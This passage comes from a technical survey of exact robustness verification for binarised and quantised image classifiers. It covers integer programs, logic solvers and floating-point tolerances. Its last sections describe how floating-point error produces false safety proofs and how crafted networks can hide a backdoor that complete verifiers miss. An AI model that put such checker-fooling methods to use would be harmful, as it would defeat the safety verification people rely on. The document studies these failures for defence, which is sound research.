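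The complete method has two phases. The first fixes units, solves one relaxation, and runs the solver's usual heuristics for finding a solution. If this does not answer the question, the second phase looks for pairs, uses them to fix more units, and runs the full branch and bound.

### Results under L1

Kim and Luedtke trained nine binarised networks on MNIST, with two to four hidden layers of 100 to 500 units and error rates from 2.3% to 7.5%. They tested each network on ten images, one of each digit, and ran their six-step search over budgets for every image. Each step had a one-hour limit, which the nine-program method divided into 400 seconds per wrong class.

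The table gives the largest L1 budget at which each method proved an image safe, averaged over the ten images, for five of the networks.

| Units per hidden layer | Nine programs | One program | With fixed units | With fixed units and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 7.23 | 7.23 | 7.23 | 7.23 |
| 300, 200 | 1.60 | 5.45 | 6.28 | 6.28 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 5.55 | 6.35 | 6.55 | 7.35 |
| 300, 200, 100 | 2.95 | 4.30 | 4.43 | 5.45 |
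| 500, 300, 200, 100 | 0.64 | 2.17 | 2.34 | 3.88 |

These budgets are lower bounds on the minimum distortion, and the search is too short to find the exact value. If the solver proves an image safe at 4 but not at 8, the last two runs narrow the range to a width of 1, or 255 levels. Narrowing the range to a single level would take eight more runs. If the solver proves the image safe at 8 but not at 16, the final range has a width of 4.

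On the smallest network, the single program settled all 60 questions, so each range has a proved lower end and a misclassified image at its upper end. On the larger networks, some ranges end at a budget where the solver ran out of time, and the true minimum could be well above that budget. A gradient-based attack might have given upper bounds in these cases, but Kim and Luedtke did not run one. Their results therefore do not show how close the verified budgets, or an attack's perturbations, are to the minimum distortion.

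Letting the solver choose the wrong label made verification 3.3 to 6.5 times faster, depending on the network. To compare the other improvements, Kim and Luedtke used the 445 combinations of network, image and budget that every version of the single program had tried:

| | One program | With fixed units | With fixed units and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-and-bound cases | 9,228 | 78 | 7.3 |
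| Time (s) | 211.7 | 40.6 | 25.5 |
| Questions settled within an hour | 376 | 388 | 431 |

The first two rows are geometric means, with each timed-out run counted as one hour. Fixing units removed most of the search but settled only 12 more questions. Adding pairs settled another 43, so the pairs mattered most for the hard questions. Pairs reduced the time by less than they reduced the number of cases, because finding the inequalities took 15.2 seconds on average, compared with 7.0 seconds for fixing alone.

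The pairs helped most in deep networks. With two hidden layers, they made almost no difference to the time. On the largest network, which has four hidden layers, they reduced the time from 276 to 68 seconds.

The relaxations explain this result. Kim and Luedtke measured the gap between the relaxation's upper bound on the lead and the best lead found, as a percentage of the largest lead the last layer could produce from any inputs. On the largest network, the gap was 180% for the plain program, 109% with fixed units and 14% with pairs. It can exceed 100% because the best lead found is often negative, while the relaxation's bound is close to the largest possible lead.

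The 445 questions underrepresent the budgets at which the methods differ most. Once one method proves an image safe and another times out, their searches continue with different budgets. The comparison therefore excludes the larger budgets that only the strongest method reached.

### Results under L-infinity and L2

Kim and Luedtke repeated the tests on one network, with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 units. The table gives the average largest verified budget, on the scale from 0 to 1:

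| Norm | Nine programs | One program | With fixed units | With fixed units and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.032 |
| L2 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.247 | 0.312 |

The best L-infinity result is about 8 levels, and the best L2 result is about 80.

Fixing units alone did not help under L-infinity. On 49 shared questions, the number of cases fell only from 1,298 to 1,265, and the time rose from 98.6 to 100.6 seconds. Adding pairs reduced these figures to 17.8 cases and 44.9 seconds and raised the number of settled questions from 37 to 44.

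A likely reason is that the L-infinity limit lets the first-layer sums change more. Ignoring the pixel range, a limit of 0.032 on each of 784 pixels allows the weighted sum of the pixels to change by up to 25. An L1 limit of 7.35 allows a change of up to 7.35, and an L2 limit of 0.312 allows about 8.7. More first-layer units can therefore switch under L-infinity, so fewer can be fixed.

Under L2, by contrast, fixing units helped a great deal. Only 22 questions were common to all versions of the single program. The plain program settled 12 of them and took 1,216 seconds on average, while the version with fixed units settled all 22 in an average of 9.3 seconds, usually without branching. Pairs gave no further improvement on these questions, but on a larger set of 49 they raised the number settled from 35 to 42 and reduced the average time from 66.3 to 41.5 seconds.

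The grid probably accounts for part of this improvement. The plain program proved images safe up to an average L2 budget of 0.051, or 13 levels. At that budget, the weighted sum in a first-layer unit can change by at most 169 levels on the grid, and the first-layer check uses this limit. The relaxation allows fractions of a level, so the sum can change by up to 364 levels there.

### Black-and-white pixels compared with 256 levels

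Before Kim and Luedtke, researchers had tried to strengthen the integer program by describing each unit more tightly. *Single-neuron convexifications for binarized neural networks* (Han and Gómez, 2021) gives the tightest possible linear description of a single unit with two-valued inputs.

Suppose a unit has three inputs, all with weight 1, and is on when at least two of them are on. The big-M constraints are

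2h ≤ h₁ + h₂ + h₃ ≤ 2h + 1.

If only the first input is on, the unit is off, but the relaxation allows h = 0.5. The tighter description adds constraints such as h ≤ h₂ + h₃, which holds because the unit cannot be on if two of its inputs are off. In this example, the constraint forces h to 0. Such constraints exist for every subset of the inputs, so there are far too many to include at once. Kim and Luedtke add them as cutting planes, repeatedly solving the relaxation and adding the constraints that its solution violates most.

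With 256 input levels, these constraints did not help. On the 445 questions, they increased the average time from 211.7 to 258.9 seconds and reduced the number settled from 376 to 370. They also left the relaxation's bound almost unchanged.

One reason is that the derivation requires inputs of 0 or 1, so the constraints do not apply to the first layer when q = 255. The relaxation can then give many first-layer units values near 0.5. If all three inputs in the example are 0.5, the big-M constraints and the tighter description both limit h to between 0.25 and 0.75.

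To check this explanation, Kim and Luedtke tested the six networks that Han and Gómez had used, which take images with only black and white pixels. Here q = 1, and the L1 budget is the number of pixels that an attacker can flip. The table shows results for two of these networks. The bound is the relaxation's upper limit on the lead, averaged over images and wrong classes.

| Units per hidden layer | Pixels flipped | Bound without | Bound with | Time without (s) | Time with (s) |
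|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 80.7 | 15.9 | 4.5 | 8.6 |
| 128 | 5 | 81.6 | 31.8 | 9.3 | 49.3 |
| 128, 128 | 1 | 45.0 | 26.4 | 5.3 | 16.3 |
| 128, 128 | 5 | 45.0 | 43.3 | 64.9 | 1,175.9 |

The constraints do tighten the relaxation with black-and-white pixels, but less when the network has a second hidden layer or the budget is larger. They never save time. In the last row, the solver reached its time limit on four of the ten images.

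Lubczyk and Neto (2024), in *Neuron Pairs in Binarized Neural Networks Robustness Verification via Integer Linear Programming*, extended this approach to pairs of units. Their constraints, like those of Han and Gómez, describe how units respond to any input. But Kim and Luedtke's rules for pairs hold only for images within the perturbation budget around one image, so they can exclude much more.

### A logic solver and a coarser input grid

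Jia and Rinard write the network as a logical formula instead of an integer program. A binarised unit is on if at least a certain number of its inputs are in the right state, so the formula consists mainly of conditions of the form "at least b of these statements are true". Ordinary logic solvers have to break each such condition into many small clauses. Jia and Rinard modified a solver to handle these conditions directly, by counting how many of the statements it has already assigned true or false.

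Pixels also have to be encoded as true-or-false variables. If a pixel can take whole-number values from a to b, Jia and Rinard use b − a variables, and the pixel's value is a plus the number of variables that are true. An extra rule makes the variables true in a fixed order, so that each value has only one representation. On the 256-level grid, an L-infinity budget of 8 levels would require up to 16 variables per pixel, or 12,544 for an MNIST image.

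Jia and Rinard's networks avoid most of these variables by rounding the input to a coarser grid before the first layer. The step is 0.61 for MNIST, which leaves three input values, with thresholds at 0.305 and 0.915. For CIFAR-10, the step is 0.064, which leaves about 16 values. They chose each step to be slightly more than twice the largest budget they test, so a pixel can cross at most one threshold and needs at most one variable.

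The coarse grid also makes many pixels impossible to change. With a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, a black pixel can rise only to 0.3, just below the first threshold, so the network receives the same value. A white pixel can fall to 0.7, which changes its rounded value.

Jia and Rinard make rounding part of the network, whereas Kim and Luedtke restrict which images the attacker can submit. Jia and Rinard's proofs therefore also cover images with continuous pixels, but only for networks that round their inputs in this way.

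The logical approach has mostly been limited to L-infinity, where the budget gives each pixel its own range. An L1 budget links the pixels, but on the 256-level grid it would again just limit the number of level variables that could differ from their original values. An L2 budget would be harder, because successive levels of a pixel add 1, 3, 5 and so on to the squared norm. Kim and Luedtke chose integer programming partly because it makes switching between the three norms easy.

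Jia and Rinard's solving times are thousands of times shorter than Kim and Luedtke's, but they trained their networks to be easy to check. They set many weights to zero and penalised high thresholds b in the counting conditions. The table shows what this penalty did to their larger convolutional networks, with solving times averaged over 40 images and a one-hour limit:

| Images and budget | Penalty | Mean solving time (s) | Accuracy without perturbation |
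|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | None | 2,443 | 98.9% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Strongest | 0.005 | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | None | 206 | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Strongest | 0.009 | 35.2% |

The penalty reduced accuracy slightly on MNIST but greatly on CIFAR-10. Kim and Luedtke used ordinary training, so the difference in solving times does not show that logic solvers are better than integer programming for the same network.

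Because the exact checks were fast, Jia and Rinard could also test whether PGD ranks networks correctly. On each dataset, they trained two architectures, each once for a small budget and once for a large one, then tested both versions at the small budget. In three of the four comparisons, the network trained for the small budget had higher accuracy under PGD but lower accuracy under the exact check. For example, the larger MNIST architecture trained for a budget of 0.1 had 95.5% accuracy under PGD and 91.7% under the exact check, compared with 94.8% and 93.7% when trained for 0.3.

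## Networks computed in integer arithmetic

Kim and Luedtke restrict pixels to whole levels, and their networks have weights of −1, 0 or 1. Quantising the inputs limits the images an attacker can submit without changing the network. Quantising the weights and activations (the outputs of hidden units) changes the network, and therefore its scores and minimum distortions.

Many deployed networks are more precise than two-valued networks but less precise than full-precision ones. Their weights and activations are integers, often of 8 bits, which saves memory and energy. In *QVIP*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) cite Tesla's driving chip, designed mainly for 8-bit networks, and present the first integer program for such networks. The pixels are integers too, so every quantity in the program is a whole number or a fixed fraction of one.

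### Multiply, rescale, round and clip

A number format with Q bits, F of them for the fractional part, stores a number u as the whole number nearest to 2^F·u. With four bits, two of them fractional, 1.2345 is stored as 5, which represents 1.25. If this four-bit format allows negative numbers, the stored value must lie between −8 and 7, so anything above 1.75 is stored as 7.

A unit in a quantised layer computes its output in four steps:

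1. Multiply each stored input by its stored weight and add up the products.
2. Rescale the sum, and add the bias on the same scale.
3. Round to the nearest whole number.
4. Clip the result to the range of the output format. In hidden layers the lower limit is 0, which does the work of the ReLU.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two inputs, two hidden units and two classes. Every number has six bits, four of them fractional, so a stored 16 stands for 1. The inputs 0.616 and 0.114 become 10 and 2. The first hidden unit has stored weights of 9 and −20 and a bias of zero, so its sum is 9·10 − 20·2 = 50. Both factors in each product are scaled by 16, so the sum is scaled by 256, and dividing it by 16 restores the usual scale. The result, 3.125, rounds to 3, which stands for 0.1875. The same unit in the full-precision network outputs 0.217.

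If the second input rises to 5, the sum is −10. Rescaling gives −0.625, which rounds to −1, and clipping raises it to 0.

### Rounding and clipping as linear constraints

A ReLU has two linear pieces, so one binary variable can describe it. Rounding and clipping together produce a staircase. In the example, each hidden unit can output any whole number from 0 to 63, and Zhang and colleagues give every step its own binary variable. Let v_t be 1 if the output y is t, and let z be the rescaled sum before rounding. Four constraints describe the unit:

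- v₀ + v₁ + … + v₆₃ = 1
- y = 0·v₀ + 1·v₁ + … + 63·v₆₃
- z ≥ −M·v₀ + 0.5·v₁ + 1.5·v₂ + … + 62.5·v₆₃
- z < 0.5·v₀ + 1.5·v₁ + … + 62.5·v₆₂ + M·v₆₃.

The first constraint selects one step, and the second sets the output. The other two keep z between that step's edges. If v₃ = 1, they become 2.5 ≤ z < 3.5, which z = 3.125 satisfies. The large constant M appears only at the two ends, where clipping allows z to be arbitrarily low or high.

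Gurobi does not accept strict inequalities, but the grid provides an exact substitute, as it did for binarised networks. In the example, z moves in steps of 1/16, so the program can replace z < edge with z ≤ edge − ε, where 0 < ε < 1/16.

With 64 binary variables per unit, the program would soon become very large, so Zhang and colleagues use interval arithmetic to find which outputs are possible within the budget. If each input can change by up to 4 levels, the first input lies between 6 and 14 and the second between 0 and 6. For the first hidden unit, z then lies between −4.125 and 7.875, so the unit's output is an integer from 0 to 8 and nine variables are enough. The second hidden unit, with weights 24 and 17, can output 9 to 27 and needs 19 variables.

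The relaxation is still weak. With M = 1,000, it can combine the lowest and highest steps to give the first unit an output of almost 8 at z = 3.125, where the actual output is 3. Replacing M at the lower end with the unit's own bound of −4.125 would reduce that output to about 5. As with ReLU networks, separate bounds for each unit give a tighter relaxation than one large constant.

The remaining constraints require the label to change. The network breaks ties in favour of the class that comes first, so a class earlier than the original label can replace it by matching its score, but a later class must exceed that score. Rounding makes ties much more common than in full precision. In the example, the original scores are 8 and 10, so the label is class 2. Raising the second input by one level changes the hidden outputs from (3, 17) to (2, 18) and the rescaled scores to 9.75 and 9.5. Both round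 to 10, so the label becomes class 1. The minimum distortion is one level in all three norms.

### Budgets in whole levels and the robustness radius

An L-infinity budget of r levels adds no variables. For a pixel that starts at u on the 256-level grid, the constraint is

max(u − r, 0) ≤ x ≤ min(u + r, 255).

L1 and L2 budgets take the same form as for the linear classifier. The program can also limit the number of changed pixels, using one binary variable per pixel to record whether it has changed.

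The published bounds for L2 seem to contain an error. An L2 budget of 9 levels allows a single pixel to change by 9, and the main constraint permits this, but the formula for the pixel's interval allows only √9 = 3. Bounds computed from that interval could exclude a valid perturbation. The tests use L-infinity budgets, so the error would not affect their results.

Zhang and colleagues define the maximum robustness radius as the largest whole-number budget within which no perturbation changes the label. The minimum L-infinity distortion is one level larger. They first tried making the radius a variable and maximising it, but this worked only for small networks. Their final method fixes the budget for each solver run, starting with 1, then 10, and going up in tens until the solver finds a misclassified image. Bisection then finds the exact radius. If the radius is 14, the solver checks budgets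 of 1, 10, 20, 15, 12, 13 and 14.

With a limit of two hours per image, this method found the radius for 68 of 100 MNIST images on a network with 64 hidden units and 6-bit weights. It took 1,042 seconds on average. On a 4-bit version of the network, it found the radius for 59 images. The mean radius was 9 levels for the 6-bit network and 5 for the 4-bit one. These averages cover only the solved images, which may differ between the two networks.

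### QVIP compared with a logic-based solver

The strongest earlier exact method, from *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020), encodes the network's arithmetic bit by bit and passes it to a logic solver. Zhang and colleagues ran this method and QVIP on the same questions, on networks with 6-bit weights and 8-bit pixels, with a limit of two hours per question. The times below are totals for the questions that both methods solved, with QVIP running on a single thread.

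| Images and hidden units | Budget in levels | Solved by logic solver | Solved by QVIP | Logic solver's time (s) | QVIP's time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 64 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 14.8 | 0.6 |
| MNIST, 64 | 4 | 54.6% | 100% | 4,800 | 10.6 |
| MNIST, 100 | 1 | 83.7% | 100% | 3,074 | 53.6 |
| MNIST, 100 | 4 | 0% | 80.8% | – | – |
| MNIST, 64 and 32 | 1 | 42% | 98% | 20,383 | 11.5 |
| MNIST, 64 and 32 | 4 | 0% | 20.4% | – | – |
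| Fashion-MNIST, 64 | 4 | 40.9% | 97.7% | 136 | 0.4 |

Across all the tests, QVIP was between 24 and about 3,900 times faster on the shared questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the many if-then-else conditions in the logic solver's bit-level description slow it down. The table also shows that adding a second hidden layer of only 32 units reduced QVIP's success rate at a budget of 4 from 100% to about 20%. Using 28 threads raised this to 24.5%.

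They then tried larger budgets and other bit widths. The next table gives the share of questions solved on the MNIST networks with 100 hidden units:

| Bits per weight | 2 levels | 4 levels | 6 levels | 10 levels | 20 levels | 30 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 95.9% | 72.2% | 64.9% | 96.8% | 100% |
| 6 | 97% | 87.9% | 61% | 27.6% | 68.8% | 91.7% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62.1% |
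| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91.7% |

For 4 and 6 bits, the middle budgets are the hardest because they are close to the minimum distortion of many images.

At a budget of 10 levels, the solved questions took 576 seconds on average with 4 bits and about 1 second with 10, although more bits might be expected to make the program harder, since a 10-bit unit has up to 1,024 possible outputs and a 4-bit unit only 16. The networks with more bits were also more robust, with nearly the same accuracy, so most of their images were probably far from the decision boundary at this budget. This comparison rests on one trained network for each architecture and bit width.

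### Why a minimal perturbation may not carry over

An exact solver can find the smallest perturbation for a full-precision network, whose owner may then deploy a quantised version. Suppose a linear classifier has two input pixels and the wrong class trails by 1 point. Raising the first pixel by one level narrows the gap by 0.36 points, and raising the second narrows it by 0.40. A total of two levels narrows the gap by at most 0.80 points, but three levels narrow it by at least 1.08, so the minimum L1 distortion is 3.

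Rounding the weights to the nearest multiple of 0.25 makes the first 0.25 and the second 0.5. Raising the first pixel by three levels, which was a minimal attack on the original classifier, now recovers only 0.75 points and fails. Raising the second pixel by three levels still works, but it is no longer minimal because two levels are enough.

Rounding the activations also means that a small change in the input may leave a unit's output unchanged. In the two-input network, lowering the first input from 10 to 9 reduces z in the first hidden unit from 3.125 to about 2.56, but the unit's output remains 3. If z is close to a rounding threshold, an equally small change can change the output by 1, more than it would in the full-precision network.

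Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) showed in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* that quantisation can make a robust network vulnerable or a vulnerable one robust. Changing the number of bits can also increase or decrease robustness. They rounded the weights of trained networks, whereas Zhang and colleagues simulated the rounding during training, which may be why the QVIP tests show a steadier gain from extra bits.

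In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) tested how well attacks transfer to networks for microcontrollers. They used three image classifiers, which recognise the CIFAR-10 classes, detect whether a person is present, and identify diseases of coffee plants. They attacked the full-precision networks, converted the adversarial images to integers, and fed them to 16-bit and 8-bit versions. The attacks transferred poorly, and worse to 8 bits than to 16. Quantisation tended to suppress small perturbations but could amplify larger ones. They attribute the failures partly to this distortion and partly to gradients that point in different directions in the full-precision and quantised networks.

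Costa and Pinto also attacked the quantised networks directly, using methods that need only the network's outputs, and report that lower precision increases the average distance to the decision boundary. The exact results from QVIP show the opposite, with the 4-bit networks less robust than the 10-bit ones. Both findings may be right, because the networks and bit widths differ. But Costa and Pinto estimated distances from attacks, and they found that quantisation makes some attacks' gradient estimates explode or vanish. A larger estimated distance could therefore mean that the attack was less effective rather than that the network was more robust.

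Transfer also depends on which networks are involved. One experiment in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) used the basic iterative method, with an L-infinity limit of 0.03, to attack a CIFAR-10 network with 2-bit weights. On the resulting images, a 1-bit network had 68% accuracy, the full-precision network had 34%, and networks with 2 to 4 bits had only 20% to 27%.

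*Breaking TinyML* (2026) reports good transfer in the opposite direction. The attacker sends 50,000 queries to an 8-bit device, trains a copy of its network on the responses, and attacks the copy. The resulting images fooled the 8-bit device and full-precision models about equally often, although in a separate comparison with other attacks the method was less effective on full precision. Because the copy was trained to imitate the quantised network, its gradients may have been more useful for the attack than those of the original.

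None of these experiments started from perturbations that a solver had proved minimal. Such perturbations are the most fragile when pixels are rounded, and they should also be the most fragile when the network is quantised, because quantising it moves the decision boundary.

### Why a finite grid does not make the search easy

An integer network has finitely many possible inputs, but far too many to check one by one, and the network gives no general rule for skipping most of them.

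In a ReLU network with continuous pixels, once the solver has fixed which units are on, it can find the best perturbation with a linear program. Quantised activations also remove this shortcut. Even after the solver has fixed the output of every hidden unit in an integer network, it still has to solve an integer program to find whole pixel levels that put each first-layer sum in the range that produces the chosen output. A fractional solution doesn't guarantee that a whole-number one exists. For example, 6x + 10y = 15 has infinitely many fractional solutions but no whole-number solution, because the left side is even whenever x and y are whole numbers.

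For one unit with small weights, a table of reachable sums, like the one for the three-pixel classifier under L2, would solve the problem. With 64 units, the table would need an entry for every reachable combination of 64 sums.

In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) prove that this difficulty is unavoidable in the worst case. They study the problem of deciding whether some allowed input produces a forbidden output. They consider fixed-point formats, which store whole multiples of a power of two, as QVIP does, and floating-point formats, which store a number's leading digits and exponent separately. The conditions on inputs and outputs can be linear, such as an L-infinity budget or a comparison of two scores, or can refer to individual bits.

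| Network and number format | Linear conditions | Bit-level conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Already stored in a fixed-point or floating-point format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact weights, with a fixed-point format given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights, with a floating-point format whose exponent has a constant width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights, with any floating-point format | NP-complete | At least PSPACE-hard, exact class open |

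For linear conditions, the problem is NP-complete whether the network uses quantised or exact rational arithmetic. As in the proof for attacks on ReLU networks, the hard cases are networks that compute logical formulas. The construction needs only simple weights, such as 0, ½ and 1, and a number format with enough bits to count the formula's clauses, so coarse rounding does not remove the difficulty.

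PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, regardless of time, and most theorists believe that it is larger than NP. Henzinger and colleagues proved that their version of the problem is PSPACE-hard, which readers often took to mean that quantisation itself makes verification harder. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the increase to the bit-level conditions, but their own results show that these conditions alone are not enough, because the problem remains NP-complete if the network is already stored in its format. The increase appears only when the format is given separately. Seven digits are then enough to specify a million bits, so a single input value may be far longer than the statement of the problem.

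These worst-case results describe how difficulty grows with network size. They do not predict how long a solver will take on a particular 8-bit classifier. In the QVIP tests, times ranged from a fraction of a second to more than two hours.

### Ising solvers and bounds on the quantisation error

QVIP uses one binary variable for each possible output of a unit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, instead number the possible outputs in binary, so 64 outputs need only six binary variables. They want to use Ising machines, which are hardware that searches for the values of binary variables that minimise a quadratic function. These machines can hold few variables, so a compact encoding matters more for them than for Gurobi. For one network with 64 possible outputs per unit, the encoding reduced the number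 of binary variables from 3,072 to 288 but raised the number of continuous variables from 112 to 3,184.

The formulation is exact for piecewise linear or piecewise constant activations. For smooth activations such as the sigmoid, it places the curve between two step functions and gives only bounds on the answer, which tighten as the steps get finer. An Ising machine is a heuristic solver, so if it finds no adversarial input, an exact check is still needed to prove that none exists.

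Li and colleagues tested networks with ReLU, sigmoid and similar activations, but no integer networks. Their staircase encoding would need a correction for QVIP's networks, because it allows either output when z lies exactly on the edge of a step. They argue that such inputs are negligible, which is reasonable for continuous pixels. But in the two-input integer network, z changes in multiples of 1/16, so about one value in 16 lies on an edge, including the 9.5 in the adversarial example. On tiny four-input networks, the optical machine found as many vulnerable samples as the exact program for ReLU, but it took 1.8 to 12 milliseconds, while Gurobi took 0.3 to 1.2.

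Another approach is to check the full-precision network and then bound how far quantisation can change its scores. If the correct class leads by at least 2 points for every perturbation within the budget, and quantisation changes each score by at most 0.8, the quantised network still leads by at least 0.4. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, compute such error bounds with zonotopes. A zonotope represents each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. If two units depend on the same pixel, the pixel's contribution can cancel when a later unit subtracts one from the other, which interval arithmetic misses.

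The method encloses the staircase-shaped graph of rounding and clipping between two parallel lines. Away from the clipping limits, for example, the output differs from the unrounded value z by at most half a unit. The resulting bounds always hold but are not exact. Adding more linear constraints tightens them but takes longer.

The tests used ten aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden units, at 6, 8 and 10 bits. The comparison is with the fast mode of QEBVerif, an earlier tool that can also refine its bounds with an integer program. The table gives the average width of the error bounds:

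| L-infinity budget, in units of 1/256 | Zonotope | Zonotope with constraints | QEBVerif, fast mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

The plain zonotope took a few milliseconds at most, and the other two methods took up to about 0.7 seconds. At a budget of 19, changing the bit width altered the widths of both zonotope bounds by less than 0.3%, although the true quantisation error should shrink with more bits. The bounds at that budget are wide mostly because the method is loose, so they can support a proof of safety only for small budgets.

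## When the solver's optimum is not the network's: tolerances and floating-point error

An integer program can describe exactly what a quantised network computes on a chip. Most networks, however, run in floating point, which rounds the result of every operation, while the integer program describes an ideal network that never rounds. The solver also computes in floating point, so it has to accept solutions that violate the constraints very slightly. For both reasons, the minimum distortion the solver reports can differ from that of the real network.

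### What a solver accepts

Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives default tolerances of 10⁻⁶ for violating each constraint and 10⁻⁵ for an integer variable's distance from the nearest integer. These tolerances are absolute, so they do not scale with the numbers in the program. IBM's *integrality tolerance* gives the same 10⁻⁵ default for integer variables in its solver CPLEX. Users can set CPLEX's tolerance to zero, but rounding may still leave small deviations.

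A big-M constraint can turn such a deviation into a large error. In the ReLU encoding, y ≤ u·s forces a unit's output y to zero when the binary variable s is 0. Suppose a perturbation lowers the unit's weighted sum to −0.3, so that the real unit outputs 0. The solver treats s = 0.00001 as zero, but the constraint then allows an output of up to 0.00001·u:

| Constant u | Where it comes from | Largest output accepted |
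|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | One very large constant for all units | 10 |
| 1,000 | A smaller constant for all units | 0.01 |
| 3 | The unit's bound over the whole pixel range | 0.00003 |
| 1.5 | The unit's bound within a budget of 0.2 | 0.000015 |

If the unit's weight into the wrong class is 1, that class scores 10 points higher in the first row than in the real network.

The solver may then accept a perturbation that does not change the network's classification and use it as the incumbent. Suppose this false incumbent has a norm of 0.030 and the true minimum is 0.034. The solver discards every case that cannot beat 0.030, including the one that contains the true minimum.

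Tolerances can also make the answer depend on how the solver works. No number satisfies both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10⁻¹⁰, but x = 0 satisfies both within the tolerance. Gurobi does not specifically search for such near-solutions, so it may report such a program as either solvable or impossible. With continuous pixels, a minimal adversarial image lies exactly where two classes tie, so it is always a borderline case of this kind.

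### Rounding in the network

Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of significant digits, about seven in the common 32-bit format, so the order of additions can affect the result. With only three digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

Software libraries and processors add a layer's products in different orders, so the same weights can give slightly different scores on different machines. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that these deviations build up in large computations such as convolutions and are large enough to invalidate many published safety proofs.

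### Failed perturbations and false proofs

If the solver returns a perturbation, the user can check whether it works by running the network once on the changed image. The test should use the same software and hardware as the deployed network, because an image whose top two scores are nearly tied may get different labels on different machines. If the perturbation fails, the user can tighten the solver's settings and try again.

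If the solver reports that no adversarial perturbation exists within the budget, it returns no image to test, and a forward pass can check only one of the images the claim covers. An attack might find a counterexample, but a failed attack does not confirm that none exists. *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (2024) similarly notes that, for integer programs in general, checking that a solution satisfies the constraints is easy, but checking that it is optimal requires going through many branch-and-bound cases.

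A minimum-distortion result is correct only if an adversarial perturbation of the reported size exists and no smaller one does. If the solver reports a minimum of 0.034, a forward pass on the perturbed input can confirm the first condition but not the second.

### False proofs about ordinarily trained networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for false proofs from MIPVerify, the tool of Tjeng and colleagues, running on Gurobi. They trained one convolutional network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, both to resist PGD, and took 32 images per dataset that MIPVerify had proved safe. The L-infinity budgets were 0.1 and 2/255. For each image, they followed three steps:

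1. Darken the image until MIPVerify only just reports it as safe.
2. Use the solver to find the allowed perturbation that brings a wrong class closest to winning.
3. Add random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel, without leaving the budget, until rounding errors put the wrong class ahead.

They repeated this for five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, a widely used software library. The table shows how many of the 32 proofs they refuted in each case:

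| Convolution method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

In total, they refuted 82 of 320 proofs. The Winograd algorithm is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, which explains the last row.

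These figures do not measure how common false proofs are on ordinary images, because Jia and Rinard moved each image to the edge of what MIPVerify certifies as safe. CROWN, a checker that uses only relaxations, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images safe but none of the darkened ones. Its loose bounds acted as a safety margin that an exact checker lacks.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested a certification method on ordinary images. The method bounds how fast the correct class's lead can shrink per unit of L2 distance, multiplies this rate by the perturbation budget, and compares the result with the lead. The checker computed in exact fractions, so any false proof had to come from rounding in the network.

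Murray used PGD to search within L2 budgets of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141 for misclassified 8-bit images near MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images that the checker had proved safe. The search found none on ordinarily trained 32-bit networks. Without the 8-bit restriction, Murray found false proofs, but only for budgets between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. This is reassuring for ordinary networks, but less so for exact solvers, because Murray's test used a conservative method with its own margin.

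### Networks designed to fool the checker

Someone who controls the weights can make the errors much larger. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built small networks in which very large values cancel and leave a small remainder that decides the label. The networks compute this remainder correctly when they run, but the solver adds the values in a different order and loses it. For every version of the basic design, Gurobi, CPLEX and the open-source GLPK wrongly reported that no adversarial input existed. The trick still worked in nearly all cases when Zombori and colleagues spread the large weights over 20 or 50 layers to make them less conspicuous.

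They then used the same idea to hide a backdoor in one of the MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues had checked. Brightening one corner pixel by 13 levels triggers the backdoor and changes the label. That change is well within the L-infinity budget of 0.1, so the true adversarial error was 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same figure as for the original network.

PGD, a gradient-based attack, found adversarial examples for more than 30% of the images with 40 steps, and another attack found them for more than 90%. These examples showed that the exact checker was wrong. But when the trigger was a pattern of several pixels, both attacks missed it, as the checker did.

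In brief tests, other checkers also gave false proofs for the backdoored network. Neurify reported all 1,000 test images as safe. Nnenum reported 180 of 980 as safe and was inconclusive on the rest. RefinePoly, which combines relaxations with integer programming, reported 33 of 980 as safe.

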